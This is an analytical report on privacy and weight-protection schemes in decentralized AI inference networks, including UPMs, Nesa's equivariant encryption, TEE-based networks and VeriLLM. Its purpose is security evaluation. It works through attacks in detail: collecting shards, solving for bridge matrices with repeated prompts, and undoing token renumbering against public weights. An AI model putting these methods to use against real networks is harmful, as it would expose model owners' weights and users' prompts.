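Long and colleagues also calculated how likely an attacker is to get a complete set of matching shards. They assume that nodes are randomly reassigned each time the shards change, and that an attacker can convert shards between neighbouring time steps but no further. Under these assumptions, the attacker needs to get the shards for every stage within three consecutive steps.

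As before, let p be the attacker's share of the nodes, R the number of replicas and S the number of stages. The chance of holding a particular stage at least once in three steps is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R)

The chance of holding all S stages in the same three steps is q^S. There are T − 2 such windows in T steps, so the chance of at least one success is about

1 − (1 − q^S)^(T−2) ≈ (T − 2)(3pR)^S

The last expression is the published bound, which works when 3pR is small. Long and colleagues suggest keeping 3pR below 0.2. The table shows what happens with 20 stages and ten replicas as the attacker's share grows. At one change every 30 seconds, 100,000 windows take about five weeks.

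| Attacker's share of nodes | Exact chance per window | (3pR)^S | Chance over 100,000 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.6 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ | 2.6 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 1% | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3% | 0.000035 | 0.12 | 69–97% |
| 5% | 0.008 | 3,325 (not a valid probability) | Practically 100% |

The 3% row gives a range because neighbouring windows share steps and so aren't independent. Counting only windows that don't overlap gives 69%, and treating all windows as independent gives 97%.

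An attacker with 0.1% of the nodes would probably collect a fixed model within 500 rounds, but has no realistic chance here. The protection disappears quickly as the attacker's share rises from 1% to 3%, and some existing networks are so small that one node is more than 3% of the total. Extra replicas also weaken it. Long and colleagues expect the attacker's share (p) to be at most 1%, with 3 to 100 replicas (R) and 10 to 100 stages (S). With a 1% share, 100 replicas and ten stages, all within those ranges, the attacker has a 60% chance of collecting the model in a single window.

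The table assumes that the network redraws every slot at each change. Long and colleagues suggest keeping nodes in their first stage instead. With 20 stages and ten replicas of each, an attacker with 3% of the nodes would fill about six of the 200 slots. If those six nodes stay where they are, they can never cover all 20 stages, however many windows pass. The attacker can reach more stages only by leaving and rejoining, and the one-minute wait keeps a single node from holding two stages within three steps.

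### Two nodes working along the pipeline

A node that stays in one stage for a long time gives an attacker another method of attack, which Long and colleagues don't analyse. The node takes part in every change at its own boundaries, and its operator can save the matrices instead of deleting them.

Suppose an attacker has one node in stage 1 and another in stage 2, so their two copies fit together. The first node leaves and keeps rejoining under new names until it lands in stage 3, while the second stays in stage 2 and records every matrix. The attacker can tell when the two nodes are in neighbouring stages because both receive the same random matrix. Once the first node is in stage 3, its new copy fits the current stage 2, and the recorded matrices connect the old copy of stage 1 to the current stage 2. The attacker now has three stages that work together and can repeat the process to the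 end of the model.

If the network assigns stages at random, an attacker needs about 20 attempts to get each new stage of a 20-stage model, or about 400 assignments for the whole model, compared with 72 without UPMs. At the price assumed earlier of one TAO per registration, UPMs would raise the attacker's cost from about $25,000 to about $138,000, which is still a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large model. A long queue for vacancies would slow the attacker down further.

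A thief can also use copies of the same stage from different times. In the 2-by-2 example, a thief who copied the first stage at the start and again after two changes has V and VB, where B is the bridge matrix. Multiplying the inverse of V by VB gives B. This works in a real transformer too, because the matrix that each layer keeps for normalization is square and has an inverse, and the weights don't otherwise change during inference.

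Full incompatibility therefore seems to give less protection than the bound implies. The attacker no longer needs all the stages in one window, only each pair of neighbouring stages in some window, because comparing the copies of each stage connects the pairs. Long and colleagues give a formula for this easier task, which they apply only to partial incompatibility:

[1 − (1 − q²)^(T−2)]^(S−1)

For an attacker with 0.1% of the nodes, 20 stages and ten replicas, it gives a 99.7% chance after 10,000 random reassignments. The published bound for full incompatibility gives about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

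### When the same input comes through twice

Long and colleagues describe one direct attack. If the same prompt goes through the model at two different times, the activations at a given boundary differ only by the bridge matrix, so an attacker who recorded both can solve for it. In the example, the attacker might have recorded (3, 4) and (2, 1) at the start, then (−4, 3) and (−1, 2) for the same inputs after two changes. Only one matrix turns the earlier vectors into the later ones, and its rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For vectors of 8,192 numbers, the attacker needs at least 8,192 independent before-and-after pairs, or slightly fewer if the matrix is known to be orthogonal.

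The researchers reply that a large network is extremely unlikely to process the same data at both times. They then consider an attacker who also holds an earlier stage and forces a match by sending the same false activations from it both times. The network could detect this by comparing a node's outputs with its past outputs and with those of other replicas.

This reply doesn't account for attackers who are also customers. Such an attacker could send a fixed set of prompts every time their node moves to a new stage. The attacker falsifies nothing, so the proposed checks wouldn't detect this. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, nine prompts of 1,000 tokens would in principle supply just enough vectors. With ten replicas and random routing, each prompt reaches the attacker's node about one time in ten, so the attacker would need about 90 requests per stage, or 1,800 for a 20-stage model. Rounding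 errors and similar tokens would raise this number, but the requests would still cost very little.

The attacker also has to recognise these prompts among other people's. This is easy with orthogonal matrices, because they preserve the lengths of the token vectors and the angles between them, so a prompt produces the same pattern after every change.

Ordinary traffic also repeats, because many applications put the same instructions in front of every user's question. The activations for those instructions don't depend on the question that follows, so they are the same each time apart from the network's changes.

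A network could look for repeated prompts and route them to trusted nodes, if it had enough of them. Until someone tests the customer attack, there is little reason to rely on UPMs for a model that outsiders can query.

### Why the Collapse attack broke other disguises

The weight disguises described earlier for models on phones and similar devices have a poor record. In those designs, a trusted execution environment (TEE) has to remove the disguise from each result the graphics processor returns. The designers used simple operations because this step has to take little computation, or there would be no benefit in using the graphics processor.

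Zhou and colleagues showed in September 2026 that seven published schemes were built from just four operations: reordering a matrix's columns, rescaling them, altering a small number of entries, and adding a low-rank mask. A low-rank mask is a matrix whose columns all lie in a space with very few dimensions. Any efficient combination of these operations comes down to

(W + S + L)DΠ

where W is the real weight matrix, S the altered entries, L the low-rank mask, D the rescaling and Π the reordering.

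None of these operations hides the directions of the columns, which can be pictured as arrows in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Reordering and rescaling change the arrows' order and lengths but not their directions. Altering a few entries barely tilts them. A low-rank mask can move them a long way, but only within the mask's few dimensions, so their positions in all the other dimensions are still visible.

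The attack, called Collapse, first compares several disguised copies of the same matrix to put their columns in a common order. It then finds the dimensions that the masks occupy and removes the masks. It matches each remaining column to the most similar one in the public model that the owner fine-tuned, which works because fine-tuning changes the columns only slightly. Finally, the attacker trains the result on a small amount of data to correct the remaining errors.

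The table shows the average accuracy of the stolen copies over ten combinations of model and task.

| Scheme | Disguise | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | A few altered entries | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Rescaling | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reordering | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, rescaling and reordering | 90.3% |
| All four operations | | 90.0% |
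| No disguise | | 91.1% |
| Everything hidden | | 62.5% |

Some of these schemes regularly changed how they disguised the weights to stop attackers from building up information. Zhou and colleagues found that this could help attackers instead, because each change gives them another view of the same weights. Collapse needs four such views to remove the low-rank masks.

This result doesn't transfer directly to UPMs. A random orthogonal matrix replaces each column it acts on with a combination of all of them, so the original directions are lost. A UPM network can mix the columns this thoroughly because the next stage's weights undo the mixing, with no extra work to recover each result. Collapse also assumes that the attacker has the whole disguised model on their own device, whereas a UPM node receives only one stage at a time.

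However, an attacker could also compare copies of the same weights from two visits to the same UPM stage to recover a bridge matrix. If the secret model were a fine-tuned version of a public one, the attacker might need only one visit. The public version of V would be close to the real one, so the attacker could look for the orthogonal matrix that best turns the public version into the disguised one. The feed-forward matrix at the end of a Llama 3 layer has 28,672 rows and 8,192 columns, which gives far more equations than unknowns. Removing the disguise this way would probably be easier than Collapse. UPMs therefore make most sense for models trained from scratch whose full weights have never been public.

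## Does Nesa's equivariant encryption hide the model or the prompt?

Nesa, a company that runs a blockchain network for AI inference, transforms models mainly to hide users' prompts and answers from its nodes, whereas Pluralis changes its shards to protect a model's weights. Nesa calls its method equivariant encryption (EE). Node operators can still copy the weights and run them. EE protects prompts largely through a secret renumbering of the model's tokens, which an operator can probably undo if the original model is public.

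Nesa's own claims go much further:

- Nesa's *Run AI models end-to-end encrypted*, the undated README of its code repository, promises "zero visibility on underlying data and full blindness on query".
- Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, Nesa's main paper on EE, claim "complete server blindness".
- Nesa's *Practical Approach*, an undated page of its documentation, promises "mathematically provable correctness and privacy".
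- Nesa's *Scalable Private Inference with HSS-EE*, also undated, claims "information-theoretic security" for a version that adds secret sharing.

### Whole models first, then shards

In its whitepaper, Nesa (2024) describes a network in which each node downloads a package containing a model's weights and the code to run it. Several nodes answer the same request, and the network combines their results. Unless the user chooses an optional hardware or cryptographic protection, every operator in the group has the whole model and the whole prompt. Nesa stores the packages on IPFS, a file-sharing network, and Arweave, a network designed for permanent storage. Nesa mentions encryption for this storage, but a node still needs usable weights to run the model.

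*Complete Security and Privacy for AI Inference in Decentralized Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2024) reports that Nesa's products split models in two ways: by layers, with nodes working in sequence, and by width, with nodes working in parallel. These correspond to pipeline and tensor sharding, so each operator holds real weights and receives real activations.

For everyday requests, such as checking the weather or filtering spam, the paper relies on the model split itself, which it calls split learning, to give users' data a "reasonable level" of protection. This claim fails for open-weight models, because an operator can usually recover the prompt from the activations. For medical or financial data, the paper proposes encrypting the vectors in selected layers.

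Zhang and colleagues offer TEEs as an alternative for both kinds of job, to protect "user data and private model parameters". They add that the only graphics cards with TEEs are high-end ones, so most TEE solutions have to run on ordinary processors. Their summary of Nesa's methods covers user privacy and correct results, but not secret weights. Their proof system does keep weights secret, but it hides a node's own weights from the central server, whereas an outside company would need to hide its model from the nodes.

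It is unclear how much of this went into use. Nesa files its documentation on homomorphic encryption and split learning under background and exploratory notes and describes it as covering its "vision and implementation".

### Renumbering the tokens

EE uses a special tokenizer that gives each token a secret number in place of its usual one. Someone also has to rearrange the model's token tables to match. Here is how this works for a vocabulary of four tokens and vectors of two numbers:

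| Token | Usual number | Secret number | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 3 | (0.2, 0.7) |
| cat | 2 | 1 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| dog | 3 | 4 | (0.8, 0.3) |
| sat | 4 | 2 | (0.4, 0.5) |

The user's program turns "the cat sat" into 3, 1, 2 and sends those numbers to the network. The node's embedding table has the vector for "cat" in row 1, the vector for "sat" in row 2, and so on, so it looks up the right vectors without knowing which words they stand for. If E is the original table, E′ the rearranged one and π the secret renumbering, then

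E′[π(i)] = E[i]

The output table has the same new order. If the model's next token is number 4, the user's program translates it as "dog".

The network transforms the model once, before anyone uses it, and the nodes then do about the same arithmetic as usual. That is why equivariant encryption (EE) can be much faster than secure multi-party computation (MPC). According to Nesa, each user has a private key, which for text is the secret renumbering of the tokens. A node that holds the token tables sees these numbers for both the prompt and the answer, so it can tell which tokens repeat.

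### A definition that no encryption at all would satisfy

Buban and colleagues define EE by two properties. Decrypting an encrypted text p must give back p, and running the model F on encrypted text must give the encrypted form of the usual result:

decrypt(encrypt(p)) = p

decrypt(F(encrypt(p))) = F(p)

Both properties are about getting correct results. A scheme whose encrypt and decrypt functions left the text unchanged would satisfy both. The definition includes no secrecy guarantee like the one in secret sharing, and neither the paper nor the documentation proves one.

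Nesa cites the number of possible keys as a reason for "the strongest security guarantees". For example, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has 128,256! possible orders, a number about 600,000 digits long.

A large number of possible keys only rules out trying them all. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, yet people solve such ciphers by hand as newspaper puzzles. They use what they know about the language to work out one letter at a time.

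Buban and colleagues consider some attacks of this kind, in which an attacker intercepts encrypted prompts and answers, then looks for a renumbering that turns them into sensible text. The attacker might use word frequencies or ask another language model to judge the result, and could search by testing random orders or swapping two tokens at a time. They give no success rates for these attacks, and they don't consider the simplest attack open to a node operator, who has the rearranged model as well as the traffic.

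### When the original model is public

In the example above, an operator who has the public model can see that the vector (0.9, 0.1) belongs to "cat". The same vector is in row 1 of the node's table, so secret number 1 means "cat". The operator doesn't need to try any of the 24 possible orders for the four tokens. For a real model, a computer could match all 128,256 rows this way almost immediately.

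Huang, Hong and Wei (2026), in *DeepInvert*, likewise conclude that renumbering alone gives limited protection because attackers can often match the vectors to public ones. They also attacked ObfusLM, a defence that combines renumbering with mixing the vectors of similar tokens. With a small language model and film reviews, their attack recovered 73.5% of the tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. They tested nine defences, but not Nesa's.

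EE might also disguise the vectors. If it only reorders the numbers within each vector, the operator can sort each vector's numbers in both tables before comparing them. More thorough disguises are harder to undo. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from ByteDance and Nanjing University that also renumbers tokens. To hide the renumbering, the system adds random noise to the token tables and multiplies the weights by secret matrices.

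Even then, matching against the public weights recovered over 30% of tokens from a 14-billion-weight model when the noise in the embedding table was half the recommended amount. At the recommended settings, it recovered between 3% and 25% of tokens, depending on the model, but less than 3% of personal details such as names and phone numbers. The defence reduced accuracy only slightly in most tests. These results suggest that a renumbering scheme can be made much stronger, but they come from the system's own developers and don't show whether Nesa takes the same precautions.

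### What happens in the inner layers

Renumbering doesn't change the activations. The node in the example looks up the usual vector for "cat", so every later layer receives the same values as in the ordinary model. An operator in the middle of the pipeline could therefore recover the prompt with the attacks described earlier, without learning the secret numbering.

Nesa states that activations are encrypted too, so EE must also change the inner layers. Buban and colleagues don't describe the operations EE uses there, but they list the functions it supports, including SiLU, which Llama models apply to each number separately in their feed-forward networks.

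SiLU allows very few disguises. SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76. If the disguise doubled the 1, the node would compute 1.76 instead of the doubled result, 1.46. If it added the 1 and the 2 together, the node would compute SiLU(3), which is 2.86, instead of the sum, 2.49. The only linear disguise that always works is reordering the numbers. The node would then see the real numbers, shuffled, at that step of each layer. Thomas and colleagues have recovered prompts from shuffled activations of open-weight models and found flaws in the security proofs for such schemes.

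The paper also contradicts itself on this point. Buban and colleagues write in one passage that activations never appear in plaintext on the server, but in another they say that EE saves time by leaving complex operations in plaintext. If a node runs those operations, its operator sees ordinary activations.

Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) describe a similar scheme in *Privacy from Symmetry* and explain its limits more carefully. The scheme rotates the activations between layers and shuffles them inside the feed-forward network. In their tests, the attacker's ten guesses included the right token at most 1.3% of the time, down from over 35% without the rotation. But the user has to fine-tune the model and keep both token tables private, and the server can still see the lengths of the vectors, the distances between them and any repeated tokens. Yukhimchuk and colleagues write that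 the method is not cryptographic and isn't meant to hide a company's model.

### Who prepares the model?

If the original model is secret, operators have no public token table to compare with the rearranged one, so equivariant encryption should hide prompts better. But whoever rearranges the token tables learns the key.

In the schemes of Lin and colleagues and Yukhimchuk and colleagues, users transform a public model themselves. If users aren't allowed to see the model's weights, its owner or the network has to transform it, and could then read any encrypted prompts it obtains. Buban and colleagues place this step on "a secure server" but don't explain who controls that server.

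Giving each user a separate key also takes a lot of storage, because each user needs a differently ordered copy of the two token tables. For Llama 3 70B, these tables take up 4.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a thousand users would need 4.2 terabytes, not counting replicas. If users shared a key instead, any of them who also ran a node could read the others' prompts on that node.

### EE leaves the weights usable

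A node operator who copies a model transformed by equivariant encryption (EE) has a working copy, even though Nesa writes that the model's parameters stay encrypted from end to end. The node doesn't need to decrypt them, since EE's main advantage is that the transformed model runs on ordinary hardware at ordinary speed.

The copy takes in and produces secret token numbers, so a thief also needs a key. The easiest way to get one is to become a customer, and the thief can then collect the shards that match it. Sharding slows this down, but shards copied months apart still fit together because the network transforms the model only once. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the thief may not need a key, because the two models' token tables will probably be similar enough to match up. The Collapse attack has already used this kind of similarity to undo other disguises.

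### Two servers and two shares

HSS-EE, which stands for homomorphic secret sharing over encrypted embeddings, is meant to keep any one server from seeing a full encrypted prompt. Nesa describes three steps:

1. The user's program looks up the token vectors, applies EE and splits each vector x into two shares, so that x = x₁ + x₂.
2. Two servers run the same transformed model, each on its own share.
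3. The user adds the two results together.

Adding the servers' outputs gives the right answer for linear steps, as in ordinary secret sharing, but not for SiLU. If x is 3 and the shares are 1 and 2, the servers get 0.73 and 1.76, which add up to 2.49 instead of the correct 2.86. Attention has the same problem.

The servers therefore have to exchange messages at these steps, as they do in MPC. Nesa mentions a "broadcasting schedule" but doesn't describe a protocol for exchanging them, so nobody can check what the messages reveal to each server.

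Nesa also doesn't specify whether HSS-EE makes its shares with modular arithmetic, as secret sharing normally does. If it uses ordinary decimal numbers instead, an unusually large share can be evidence that the secret is large.

The documentation lists resistance to collusion as an advantage of HSS-EE, but its threat model assumes that an attacker controls at most one of the two servers. Two colluding operators could add their shares to recover the EE-encrypted prompt, and on an open network one person could own both servers. HSS-EE also adds no protection for the weights, since each server runs the full transformed model.

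### How fast is it?

Buban and colleagues compared EE with ordinary inference on three small text classifiers, using 5,000 film reviews, and on Llama, using 2,000 shared chatbot conversations and the chat questions in MT-Bench. The fidelity score compares the model's confidence in its first token or category with and without EE, and 100% means no difference.

| Model and set-up | Ordinary time | Time with EE | Change | Fidelity |
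|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, one request at a time | 39.02 s | 39.27 s | +0.6% | 92.38% |
| Sentiment-BERT, one at a time | 39.16 s | 39.08 s | −0.2% | 88.35% |
| RoBERTa-base, one at a time | 40.31 s | 39.98 s | −0.8% | 99.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time | 418.58 s | 455.68 s | +8.9% | 99.999% |
| Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM, 256 at a time | 293.88 s | 292.33 s | −0.5% | 99.999% |

EE is fast, but the README's figure of less than 0.1% extra time doesn't match the 8.9% result. According to the README, EE's results are also identical to the ordinary model's, but two of the classifiers scored only 88% and 92% for fidelity. Buban and colleagues don't explain the difference, name the hardware or report a test on a network of separate nodes.

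Nesa reports that HSS-EE takes 0.7 to 0.85 seconds to generate one token with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on NVIDIA A100 graphics cards. FuseFSS, one of the MPC systems described earlier, took 5.6 to 8.9 seconds per pass on a model of the same size. The two figures aren't comparable until Nesa explains how HSS-EE handles the nonlinear steps. Nesa also doesn't give the prompt length or the network delay.

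### Public tests and outside criticism

Nesa has published two demonstration models and invited people to break equivariant encryption (EE) in a contest called "Hack EE". The README gives no results. Even if nobody has won, that would be weak evidence of security unless we knew how many people tried and what information they had.

Nesa's demonstrations can't show that a prompt is secret, because their keys are public. For the Llama demonstration, Nesa keeps the weights on its own server but lets people download the tokenizer, which converts the secret numbers back into text. The other model is a small sentiment classifier. For one version of it, the file list in Protect AI's *nesaorg / distilbert-sentiment-encrypted-community-v1* from December 2024 includes the weights, tokenizer and vocabulary.

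The only outside analysis of EE itself seems to be a short GitHub post by SamKG, *Confusion about encryption*. SamKG ran two sentences through the sentiment model's tokenizer. The words "feel much safer" became 7721, 27061 and 310 both times, and the markers at the start and end of the text kept their usual numbers, 101 and 102. SamKG argued that the server could easily recover the text if it had the tokenizer, and could otherwise work out the mapping with simple statistics. An archived copy of the post shows no reply from Nesa.

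The point about statistics may be too strong. Lin and colleagues tried to match tokens by how often they occurred in medical texts encrypted with their own system. Even when the attacker could compare them with other texts from the same collection, the right token was among the ten best guesses only 3% of the time. Matching the token tables to the public model looks far more effective for an operator who has those tables.

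### The claims one by one

| Nesa's claim | What it concerns | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Split learning gives user data reasonable protection | Prompts | Unsupported for open-weight models |
| EE hides prompts and answers from nodes | Prompts and outputs | Unsupported for open-weight models; not specified enough to judge for secret ones |
| Activations stay encrypted | Prompts and outputs | Not specified enough to judge |
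| EE's privacy is mathematically provable | Prompts and outputs | Unsupported |
| Parameters stay encrypted | Weights | Unsupported as protection against copying |
| EE gives the same results as the ordinary model | Accuracy of outputs | Supported for Llama 3.1 8B; contradicted for two small classifiers |
| EE adds almost no delay | Speed | Supported by Nesa's own tests, except for Llama 3.1 8B with one request at a time |
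| HSS-EE has information-theoretic security if the servers don't collude | Prompts and outputs | Not specified enough to judge |

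## What do other decentralized inference projects claim, and what do their nodes see?

Nesa designed its own encryption scheme, while most other decentralized inference projects rely on MPC, trusted execution environments (TEEs), or plain sharding with checks that the output is correct. The networks that use TEEs come closest to backing their privacy claims with a working design, and those claims mainly concern prompts. These projects serve open-weight models, so they have few secret weights to protect.

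### Ritual and Nillion: MPC on paper, TEEs in use

Ritual, which is building a blockchain for AI, announced a partnership with Nillion, whose technology computes on secret-shared data. Users would be able to hide their inputs from the nodes that run a model, and the model's owner would be able to let others run it without revealing its weights. Nillion would set up a dedicated cluster of nodes to watch Ritual's blockchain for requests, compute on the shares and return results for the user to combine.

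A node in this design would see only shares. According to the announcement, reconstructing the model would be difficult "aside from collusion", but a later passage contradicts this by describing MPC as "eliminating trust assumptions". Collusion is a serious concern because one company would set up the whole cluster. Ritual doesn't specify who would operate the nodes or how many would have to collude to recover a model.

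The undated announcement is written in the future tense, with proofs of concept promised for the following weeks. Ritual also wrote that MPC "scales today", but the systems described earlier take seconds to minutes per token even with small models.

Nillion's current language-model service runs in a TEE instead. *Private LLMs with nilAI* says the service hides prompts from the cloud provider and signs every answer. The service offers two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from the Qwen3.6 family. *Start Building* lists secret sharing among Nillion's libraries for handling data.

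Nillion combines secret sharing with a TEE when a model needs to consult private documents. According to Nillion's *Key concepts*, a user's program disguises pieces of text before storing them, and Nillion keeps the vectors used to search them as secret shares. Secret sharing protects the documents in storage and during the search, but the model receives the actual text of any relevant piece, so the TEE has to protect it from then on.

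### COCOON: private from the GPU's owner

COCOON, the Confidential Compute Open Network, pays GPU owners in the cryptocurrency TON to run AI models. HODL FM's *Cocoon a decentralized AI compute network* reports that Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, announced its launch on 30 November 2025 and promised "100% confidentiality".

COCOON promises that requests and responses are "known only to the client". The client sends a request to a proxy, which passes it to a worker that runs the model. Both the proxy and the worker use Intel TDX, a type of TEE that encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key the machine's owner doesn't have. Before sending anything, the client checks the proxy's attestation, a signed hardware report of what software the TEE is running. The proxy checks the worker's attestation the same way. A list on the blockchain shows which software versions and models COCOON has approved.

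The worker's owner chooses a model and supplies an access token for Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. According to COCOON's guide for GPU owners, the owner can also view performance statistics and service logs. The TEE should hide prompts from the owner, as long as the approved software doesn't write them to those logs.

The promise is narrower than it sounds because the "client" is software that runs on an app company's servers, such as Telegram's, rather than on the user's device. Telegram's *AI features* says the app sends a user's draft message to Telegram for proofreading or translation, so Telegram receives the text before COCOON does. This makes little difference for the summaries of channel posts announced in Telegram's *AI Summaries, New Design and More* (2026), because Telegram already hosts the posts. COCOON is still developing a version of the client for users' own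 devices.

Users also depend on the COCOON team, which currently runs all the proxies and manages the list of approved software. If the team approved a version that recorded prompts, machines running it would still pass attestation. Outsiders can partly check for this because COCOON publishes its source code and lets anyone rebuild the software and compare it with the released version.

### Chutes: the same platform with and without TEEs

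Chutes, which runs models on Bittensor miners' machines, says its whole network uses end-to-end encryption. In its standard mode, data is encrypted only while it travels between the user, Chutes' servers and the miner, whose machine decrypts it to run the model. Chutes acknowledges in its list of threats that standard protection doesn't stop someone with full control of a machine from reading its memory. The miner normally has that control, so they could read the prompts, answers and weights.

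In TEE mode, Chutes uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA feature that encrypts data travelling between the processor and the graphics card. Before a model starts, Chutes checks attestation reports from both chips. A node that fails the check doesn't get the key to its encrypted disk.

Chutes' *Secure, Private, and Isolated Compute* reports that 10 of the 18 models in the catalogue had this protection on 8 November 2026. This doesn't match the claim in Agar's *End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference with Post-Quantum Cryptography* that every Chutes GPU instance runs inside a TEE. However, Chutes' *Private inference* lists eight models with a price of zero and no context length, so the eight unprotected models may not have been in normal use.

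Ordinary requests in TEE mode still pass through Chutes' servers, which encrypt them for the miner, so Chutes could read them. In a separate mode, the user's program encrypts the prompt with a key that belongs to the TEE, so Chutes handles only the encrypted text, routing information, and token counts for billing.

The user's program gets this key from Chutes. Checking the attestation proves that the key belongs to a TEE, but Agar lists the check as optional. Users who skip it have to trust Chutes not to substitute its own key. Chutes also warns that an attestation report in the right format still has to be verified. Web browsers don't do this automatically. In 2024, Lee and colleagues proposed that users of the Atoma network install a local program to verify the TEE, or rely on a check recorded on the blockchain.

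Agar also claims that compressing messages before encrypting them prevents their length from revealing anything. This is wrong because longer texts usually still produce longer compressed messages. Chutes receives the token counts unencrypted in any case.

The company a customer deals with may not run the machine either. Phala is another TEE provider, and its model page *Qwen* (2026) lists Phala as the provider but describes the model as a TEE deployment "via Chutes".

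COCOON and Chutes both run a complete model on each node instead of splitting it among operators. If one TEE fails, its operator gets all the model's weights as well as the prompts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that attestation alone isn't enough when anyone can host the hardware, since an operator can physically attack it.

### Plain sharding: Parallax, Shard and Mesh LLM

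Gradient, the company behind much of the work on VeriLLM, also develops Parallax, which splits a model into a pipeline. Gradient first released it in October 2025 as software for building "your own AI cluster". It doesn't matter what each node can access if one person owns all the machines, but when strangers own them, each operator has usable layers and can read the activations that enter them.

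In *Shard*, the developer leyten reports running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, on seven graphics cards in six US states. It generated about 30 tokens per second, five times the speed that Petals advertised for a model less than a tenth of the size. leyten accurately writes that "No node ever holds the whole model", but each card held 106 billion weights on average. A node's operator could use the attacks described earlier to recover prompts from the activations.

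Mesh LLM splits some models by layer, but its README describes a different method for mixture-of-experts models, with no traffic between nodes during inference. This avoids the network delays that usually slow expert sharding. However, a single node processes the entire request, so its operator receives the text itself.

### How VeriLLM checks an answer

Gradient and several universities developed VeriLLM to catch nodes that return incorrect results, for example by running a smaller model to save money. The model is split into stages, and a group of nodes holds identical weights for each one. *VeriLLM* describes the following process:

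1. A scheduler picks one node in each group to do the work and several others to verify it. It uses a random draw that anyone can check afterwards.
2. Each working node sends the scheduler its activations for every token, along with a signed fingerprint of them. The scheduler stores the activations and passes them to the next stage.
3. When the answer is complete, the scheduler sends each verifier the activations that entered its stage. Verifiers for the first stage get the prompt and answer instead.
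4. The verifiers run all the tokens through their layers in a single pass. They publish a fingerprint of their results before the scheduler shows them the working node's results.
5. The verifiers compare the results and submit sealed verdicts. The scheduler then picks random positions in the activations, and the verifiers have to reveal their numbers at those positions. A verifier that skipped the work can't supply them.
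6. A smart contract checks the revealed numbers, counts the verdicts, and pays or penalises the nodes.

The comparison must allow for small rounding differences between chips. When a Mac and an NVIDIA card ran the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 1,240 of 3,584 numbers matched exactly, and almost all the others were close. When the NVIDIA card ran a compressed version of the model, only 29 matched exactly. With the chosen thresholds, the test caught 99.85% of the attacks but also rejected 1.9% of honest runs. A node can dispute a rejection by requesting a second check from a larger group.

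### Where the 1% comes from

Verification in VeriLLM is fast because the verifiers already have the whole answer. In the main test, the model processed a 512-token prompt and generated 128 tokens. The working nodes had to generate the 128 tokens one at a time, rereading their weights from memory for each. The verifiers processed all 640 tokens together, which uses a graphics card much more efficiently.

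The estimate that verification takes about 1% of the cost of inference is harder to support. The paper's formula for the relative cost is

prompt tokens / (prompt tokens + answer tokens)

For the main test, the formula gives 512/640, or 80%. It gives 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. It also doesn't measure the work involved, since verifiers process the answer tokens too.

In the paper's measurements, inference took 1,278 milliseconds, the verifiers' pass took 33, and the blockchain steps took 15. The verifiers' pass was 2.4% of the total time, or 3.5% with the blockchain steps. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average verification overhead of 0.78%. This may cover only the cryptographic operations, which were 0.8% in another measurement.

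These percentages measure waiting time. A verifier does about as much arithmetic as the node it checks, because both run the same tokens through the same layers. Three verifiers per stage use three times as much processor time as one, even if they work simultaneously. The measurements come from ten machines on a fast local network, and the smart contracts ran on a test blockchain. On current evidence, VeriLLM's checks still add little waiting time, a few percent, though slower connections could increase it.

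### Why a correct answer proves nothing about secrecy

A correctness check accepts or rejects a node's work based only on what the node sends during the job, including its activations, fingerprints and signatures. A node can send exactly the same messages while also copying its weights or recording the prompt, so the check can't detect either.

VeriLLM's tests covered compressed models, truncated answers, forged outputs and verifiers that skipped their work. All of these change the messages a node sends, but copying the weights doesn't.

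### Checking by recomputation spreads the weights

Verifiers can repeat a stage's work only if they have the same weights. With three verifiers per stage, at least four nodes must hold each stage's weights.

Suppose a model has seven stages, each held by one node, and a fifth of the network's operators pool what they copy. The chance that they have every stage is 0.2⁷, or about 0.001%. With four randomly chosen nodes per stage, it becomes

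(1 − 0.8⁴)⁷

or 2.5%. If two-fifths of the operators collude, the chance rises from 0.16% to 38%. VeriLLM's guarantee of correct results assumes only that most verifiers are honest, so it could still hold in a network where the weights were very likely to leak.

Many networks keep several replicas anyway in case machines go offline, and these can double as verifiers. Recomputation then requires no extra copies, but it prevents the network from keeping fewer. VeriLLM also makes collusion easier to organise. Its nodes register the part of the model they hold and their network address on the blockchain, so an attacker can look up which operators to approach.

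More people also see users' data. With three verifiers, four first-stage operators receive the full prompt and answer, so they don't have to reconstruct them from activations. The scheduler's operator sees even more, because the scheduler handles the text and stores every stage's input and output. If the weights were secret, that operator could use these records to train replacements for missing stages without recruiting the nodes on either side.

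*VeriLLM* lists "limited privacy guarantees" as a limitation, but the leak it describes is the small sample of activations that verifiers reveal on the blockchain. The protocol exposes much more by giving the full text and activations to verifiers and the scheduler.

Other kinds of checking also require access to the weights. Chutes tests whether a miner has the right model by asking it for the hash, or fingerprint, of a randomly chosen part of the weight files. To verify the hash, the checker needs the same file or a list of answers prepared by someone who has it. This is easy when the model is on Hugging Face. For a secret model, the owner would have to give the checker a copy or prepare the questions and answers in advance.

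### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check a computation without having the weights. The node first publishes a commitment c, which fixes the weights W without revealing them. For a prompt x and an answer y, it then proves this statement:

There are weights W that match c, and running the model with W on x gives y.

The verifier learns that the statement is true but nothing more about W. Unlike in VeriLLM, verifiers therefore don't need copies of the model. But the node that creates the proof has to run the model, so it needs the real weights.

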